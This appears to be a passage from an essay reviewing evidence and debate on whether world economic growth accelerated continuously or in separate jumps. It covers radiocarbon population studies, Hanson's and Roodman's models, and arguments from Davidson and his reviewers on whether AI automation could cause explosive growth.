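Long-run averages avoid some of this problem. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly analysed 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (2016). They found that the foragers there grew by about 0.041% a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, which doubles a population roughly every 1,700 years. European societies that were farming or taking up farming grew at about the same rate.

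At that rate, a population becomes about 18 times as large in 7,000 years. With B at 0.55, its growth rate should have risen nearly fivefold over that time. The comparison is rough, because Kremer's theory is about the population of everyone who shares ideas, not the inhabitants of two American states. Zahid and colleagues also fitted an exponential curve to the counts, not a hyperbolic one. Even so, their result casts some doubt on continuous acceleration, and equally on the idea that farming caused a lasting jump in growth.

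Zahid and colleagues compare their rate with one calculated from published estimates of world population, which is also about 0.04%, and treat the match as independent confirmation. But those estimates come from the compilers of HYDE, who draw on McEvedy and Jones's atlas, so the check has the same weaknesses as the atlas.

If the population had grown at the same rate for the 50,000 years before 1800, when it reached a billion, it would have started with only a few people. Zahid and colleagues accept that there were more, so average growth must have been slower before the period they studied. This is compatible with either a gradual acceleration or a single change in the growth rate.

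Other archaeologists find that farming raised growth. Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014), in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, used the proportion of immature skeletons in cemeteries as a sign of fertility. Both the cemeteries and radiocarbon dates indicated faster growth after farming arrived. Zahid and colleagues object that this proportion reflects births but not deaths, so it cannot give a growth rate by itself.

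The two findings may differ partly because they cover different timescales. In Zahid and colleagues' data, populations often grew or shrank over a century more than ten times as fast as the long-term average, so a real farming boom could disappear in an average over several thousand years. They also calculate that, at the death rates of modern foragers, raising births from 4.11 to 4.15 per woman would double the long-term growth rate. Because growth stayed so slow for so long, they suggest that something, perhaps climate or human biology, kept births and deaths closely in balance.

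Christiano doubts that radiocarbon can measure changes in growth when people are also changing how they live and what they leave behind. Farmers, for example, may produce more datable remains per person than foragers. He also suspects that researchers identify the start of intensive farming by looking for the point where growth speeds up. Random shocks to a continuously accelerating population would also produce spurts, and researchers could then fit two separate curves around them. Garfinkel accepts that the starting dates may have been chosen partly after the fact, and gives about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data are close to useless for choosing between the two views.

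Newer methods can deal with part of this objection. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* (2021) uses radiocarbon dates directly to estimate when population growth changed, while allowing for small samples and for distortions from converting radiocarbon measurements into calendar years. On the Japanese island of Kyushu, the method places a change in growth about 100 years after the earliest evidence of rice farming. Researchers dated that evidence separately using plant remains, so they did not have to infer the start of farming from the population curve. The period studied is too short to compare with long-run growth elsewhere, and the method does not resolve Christiano's worry that farmers and foragers leave different amounts of material behind.

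## Steady acceleration or separate jumps, and what each means for forecasts

If the figures from before 1700 are too poor to tell whether growth was already speeding up, other evidence is needed to choose between continuous acceleration and a phase transition. Garfinkel leans towards a phase transition and gave his reasons in an addendum to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, where he warned readers that he was presenting only one side.

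### The case for a phase transition

As far as Garfinkel can tell, most prominent economic historians believe that the Industrial Revolution changed how growth works. Robert Allen, for example, starts with the expansion of trade in early modern Europe, which brought a boom to England and pushed its wages unusually high. High wages and cheap coal made it worthwhile to invent and run labour-saving machines. Jobs in manufacturing and trade also encouraged people to learn to read and calculate. Growth that had begun with trade could then continue through invention, and it spread to other countries.

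Industrialisation also began in a very small part of the world. Britain produced far more than its share of the key inventions. China was similarly advanced and had about 30 times as many people, but historians usually think its technology barely improved in the same period. This is hard to reconcile with a theory in which more people produce more ideas.

Size explains little about growth in modern countries either. For much of North Korea's history, South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast, mainly because North Korea's institutions held it back. Garfinkel suggests that every country may have faced similar barriers before the Industrial Revolution. But South Korea could copy much more foreign technology than eighteenth-century Britain could. Davidson also points out that models of self-reinforcing growth don't require larger economies to grow faster than smaller ones,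 because a small country can use what a large one invents.

The sources of growth seem to have changed too. Between about 200 and 1800, much of China's growth came from new crops, reclaimed land and larger markets, and little came from better machines. Nearly all energy came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. Waterwheels could drive only machinery right next to them. Fossil fuels, and later ways of storing and transmitting energy, removed what Garfinkel sees as a soft ceiling on output.

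### Christiano's answers

Christiano argues that a model with separate exponential growth for foraging, farming and industry has more adjustable numbers than a single accelerating curve. The extra numbers make almost any history easier to fit, but also make each particular version of the model less likely before anyone looks at the data. He thinks people take the three-exponential model seriously mainly because of a folk belief that farming and industry were sudden revolutions. In his view, Garfinkel can't rely on that belief while dismissing guesses about ancient populations.

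Christiano also thinks three exponentials fit the years since 1500 very badly, because growth rose over several centuries instead of stepping from one constant rate to another. Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the best-known version of the model, supports him on this. Hanson fitted sums of exponentials to two million years of world output. Three terms fitted visibly worse than four, and the extra term, with a doubling time of 58 years, seemed only to smooth the transition from farming to industry.

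Garfinkel replies that he has no reason to expect an economy in transition to follow the sum of two exponentials. He isn't committed to exponential growth within each era either. He thinks growth was most likely irregular, under a rough upper limit that rose from one era to the next. This is easier to believe than three periods of clean exponential growth, but it is hard to test because it rules out so little. Christiano objects that adding revolutions of unpredictable size and timing brings Garfinkel close to saying that growth sometimes accelerates and might do so again soon. Garfinkel accepts this and thinks this much uncertainty may be justified.

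Garfinkel and Christiano also disagree about what a long list of causes proves. Garfinkel names seven differences between farming and industrial economies, including energy, transport, education, finance, attitudes to commerce and organised research. Christiano argues that if these had changed at different times, growth would have risen gradually. A jump requires them to change together, and he says Garfinkel hasn't explained why they would. Garfinkel answers that historians generally believe they did change within the same few centuries, and that accounts such as Allen's connect several of them. He admits that these connections don't fully satisfy him.

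Coal doesn't settle whether growth accelerated steadily or jumped, because growth picked up before coal was important. Garfinkel agrees that coal mattered little until the nineteenth century. Christiano finds a jump more plausible for the start of farming. If the food people gather hardly increases while the food they grow increases steadily, the total food supply will grow faster once farms provide a large share of it.

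The gap between Britain and China doesn't trouble Christiano either, because in a model as noisy as Roodman's, chance could shift an industrial revolution by about 500 years. He also saw signs of acceleration in China, where the population more than doubled in the eighteenth century. Garfinkel attributes that surge largely to American crops that grew on land unsuited to rice or wheat. By one set of estimates, China's industrial sector shrank by half between 1600 and 1840, and income per head fell by about a quarter. Christiano accepted that the surge was probably a blip, but still thought China had a good chance of growing and innovating rapidly within another 500 years. If chance matters that much, Britain's lead doesn't count against continuous acceleration, but the date of the Industrial Revolution is also little evidence for it.

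His most useful point is that evidence should be counted in doublings of output rather than years, because he expects the wait for the next acceleration to be a small multiple of the current doubling time. In Roodman's series, output doubled about 7.4 times in the 11,500 years before 1500 and about 8.1 times in the 519 years after. The two periods therefore count almost equally, even though the first was far longer, and a few flat millennia in antiquity are only weak evidence against acceleration.

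Counting this way also gives the recent slowdown more weight. World output has doubled nearly four times since 1950, yet growth was slower in the 2010s than in the 1960s. Christiano agrees that decades of stagnation should raise the probability of further stagnation.

### Why separate jumps still suggest another one

Someone who accepts separate jumps might expect growth to stay roughly as it is. Hanson drew the opposite conclusion. His preferred model combines the output x of an older mode of growth with the output y of a newer one:

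total output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1 this is a plain sum. The switch is more sudden when a is larger and very gradual when a is close to 0. Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for the start of farming and 0.094 for the start of industry. He treats the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years, as a mode that came before hunting.

| Mode | Doubling time | Year it became the larger part | Speed compared with the previous mode |
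| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |

If another mode arrived with a similar increase in speed, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The date is much less certain. If industry multiplied output as much as farming or hunting did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates from 2067 to 2120. Hanson concluded that, if one took the pattern seriously, a very dramatic change was likely within the next century. In another version of the abstract, Hanson writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" this.

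The pattern in Hanson's model rests on very few transitions, and the model overestimates recent growth, as Roodman's does. When two modes contribute equally, Hanson's formula makes total growth the average of their rates. Industry's rate is about 11% a year and farming's is close to zero, so the model implies growth of about 5.5% in 2020. In Roodman's series, growth was 2.9% in 2019.

Hanson suggests that new growth modes may become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, or that larger economies get more chances to discover them. In either case, jumps would depend on scale, much as growth does in Kremer's theory. Roodman adds that if each jump brings the next one sooner, a series of jumps also leads to a singularity.

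If Garfinkel were fully convinced that growth had jumped twice, he would put the outside-view chance of at least one more jump above 50%, depending on the prior. That estimate doesn't specify a time frame, and the next jump could be centuries away. He expects a hyperbolic extrapolation to give a higher probability.

Christiano thinks history supports only a "maybe, maybe not" about a takeoff soon. He considers continued acceleration the most likely course, but he distrusts the dates Roodman's model produces. He treats history mainly as a reason not to presume that the future will resemble the recent past, and then looks at what is happening in technology.

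Roodman thinks separate jumps are quite plausible and gives significant weight to the possibility that they are all in the past. His takeaway from his own model is its fat tail, the high probability it gives to extreme outcomes. Even a little weight on the model makes expected future output infinite. Any model with a singularity would have the same effect, so that average is a poor guide and the probabilities are more informative. Someone who gives the model 10% weight, and otherwise expects ordinary growth, would put the chance of an explosion by 2059 at a little under 10%.

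A commenter under Garfinkel's post suggested that the world may be running out of transformative inventions, in which case growth will fade. The economic historian Anton Howes explained in the same discussion why growth could fade even if invention continues. The gains from each invention run out as people finish adopting it, so growth depends on how quickly new ones follow. An invention also has little effect on total output if it improves only a small sector, as manufacturing was in medieval times and farming is in rich countries today.

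### Davidson's argument from automation

Roodman extends the curve of past growth, whereas Davidson asks what made growth accelerate and whether AI could bring that cause back. Davidson attributes the acceleration to a loop in which more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. The loop stopped when birth rates fell. If AI systems could replace human workers in research and in producing goods, people could use extra output to build more AI systems, which would restart the loop with machines in place of people.

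Without such AI, Davidson doesn't trust models like Roodman's to describe this century. Taken literally, Roodman's model predicts that explosive growth will begin in 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. Davidson built a version that keeps the acceleration but starts from actual recent growth of about 3.5% a year, which delays explosive growth by about 40 years.

Davidson has another argument that doesn't rely on ancient data. Extra laptops stop adding to output once nobody is left to use them, but AI could supply both the laptop and the user. When he changes standard models of modern growth so that capital can replace labour this well, the models typically predict explosive growth too.

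Garfinkel still thinks the feedback between people and ideas probably mattered in the past. One reason is that Kremer's five isolated regions ranked in the same order by technology in 1500 as by population in 10,000 BCE, which had a 1 in 120 chance of happening at random. He also accepts that important structural changes took place around the Industrial Revolution.

Davidson puts the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time to cause explosive growth this century at more than 30%, and the chance that it then does so at more than one in three. Together these give his estimate of more than 10% for explosive growth this century. In an appendix he puts the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30%, which is consistent with that minimum. He considered forecasts that put the probability of human-level AI by 2080 between 15%, in his own earlier work, and about 70%, from his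 colleague Ajeya Cotra. His 10% estimate depends much more on such judgements about AI than on the value of B before 1700.

Most economists were far more sceptical. In a survey that Davidson cites, every expert thought it 90% likely that income per head would grow by less than 5% a year on average to 2100. But they saw only twentieth-century figures, and the survey had no question about explosive growth.

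### Reviewers on extrapolation and bottlenecks

Davidson argues that growth has already risen from 0.3% to 3%, so nobody should dismiss another tenfold rise out of hand. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, the economist Benjamin Jones replies that the tenfold figure depends on a very uncertain starting point. If early growth was 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. History reliably shows an increase of about three percentage points, which is little precedent for an increase of nearly thirty points.

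Davidson concedes that the ratio is sensitive, but imagines an economist in 1600 using the same argument to rule out growth of 3%. Davidson would also count only growth rates that lasted through several doublings, which excludes arbitrarily low ones. His reply shows that an unprecedented rate is possible, but it doesn't make 30% likely, and he doesn't claim that it does.

Jones's stronger objection is that bottlenecks limit growth. When people become very good at producing something, its price falls and it becomes a smaller part of the economy. In 2018 an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine, but agriculture is now only a couple of percent of American GDP. Activities that improve slowly make up more and more of the total. Self-driving cars could replace drivers, for instance, but adding more of them wouldn't make journeys much faster.

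How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily people can replace one kind of output with another. Suppose AI makes half of all tasks infinitely productive while the inputs to the other half stay fixed. In the standard formula, output rises by a factor of 2^(σ/(1−σ)). Davidson uses σ = 2/3, which gives a fourfold rise. Jones had calculated a rise of only 50%, which would require a σ of about 0.37. Even a fourfold rise equals only a little over five years of growth at 30% a year. Growth would continue beyond that only if AI improved the remaining tasks or created new things that people value, as Davidson hopes it would.

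Jones also expects displaced workers and owners of old equipment to resist. He thinks research will face delays too, because AI can't speed up an experiment that needs a new particle collider. Davidson answers that one region that allowed full automation could outgrow the others or push them to allow it too. By the end of the exchange, Jones finds a decade of 30% growth more plausible than sustained growth at that rate, which would multiply income 250 billion times over a century. In *Comments from reviewer*, an unnamed economist reached a similar view, calculating that 30% growth would raise average income to $4 billion a year in about 46 years. By then, people might have little reason to want more output.

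Anton Korinek, in *Comments on GWP Growth*, is more doubtful about extrapolation itself. He gives the example of the largest organisms on Earth, which stayed tiny for billions of years and then grew faster and faster, up to the dinosaurs. Extending that curve would give animals tall enough to touch the Moon. Korinek prefers to explain the Industrial Revolution as a structural break, and he thinks advanced AI could cause another. If so, the existing growth trend can't be used to predict when such AI will arrive. He recommends watching whether machines are steadily becoming better substitutes for labour, and he saw no clear sign of this in the data. He also warns that AI could advance rapidly while measured GDP stagnates, because GDP counts what is produced for humans and not what AI systems produce for one another.

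Davidson accepts that growth models, including his own, may leave out something essential. He argues that this ignorance also makes it hard to rule out explosive growth.

Karnofsky had used Roodman's projection to argue that this could be the most important century in history. In *A note on historical economic growth* (Cold Takes, 2021), he considers what would change if Garfinkel were right. He would replace Roodman's extrapolation with something like Hanson's, which also points to dramatic acceleration this century. The theoretical case for AI-driven growth would remain, but with less historical support. He thinks his arguments would be weaker but his conclusions would still look about right. Hanson's dates are an unreliable substitute for Roodman's, but the argument from automation doesn't depend on either.

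### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent work relies even less on the ancient record. *GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, models how investment in computing and better algorithms lets AI take over more tasks, and how the extra output then pays for more investment. Its forecasts depend on assumptions such as how much computing power full automation would need and how quickly companies can expand their investment, rather than on a historical trend in GWP.

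Other new research casts doubt even on steady exponential growth. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found that across countries and periods, productivity (how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital) rises by a roughly constant amount, not a constant percentage. If productivity is 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2%, but at 200 the same gain is only 1%. If the growth equation were applied to productivity instead of output, B would be −1. Professional forecasts fit this pattern better than they fit exponential growth.

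*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) finds that productivity in the distant past grew linearly, with breaks where the size of the gains changed. This looks more like separate jumps than continuous acceleration. But GWP rises with population as well as productivity, and the finding offers little evidence about an economy in which AI does the research.

Past technologies give another reason for caution. One participant in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* argues that electricity and computers transformed daily life, but American growth stayed close to 2% a year. The economist William Nordhaus applied seven tests for signs of approaching explosive growth to data up to 2014. According to Davidson, five pointed the other way, and two suggested that growth was moving so slowly in that direction that it would become explosive only around 2100. Those data predate nearly all of the current AI boom.
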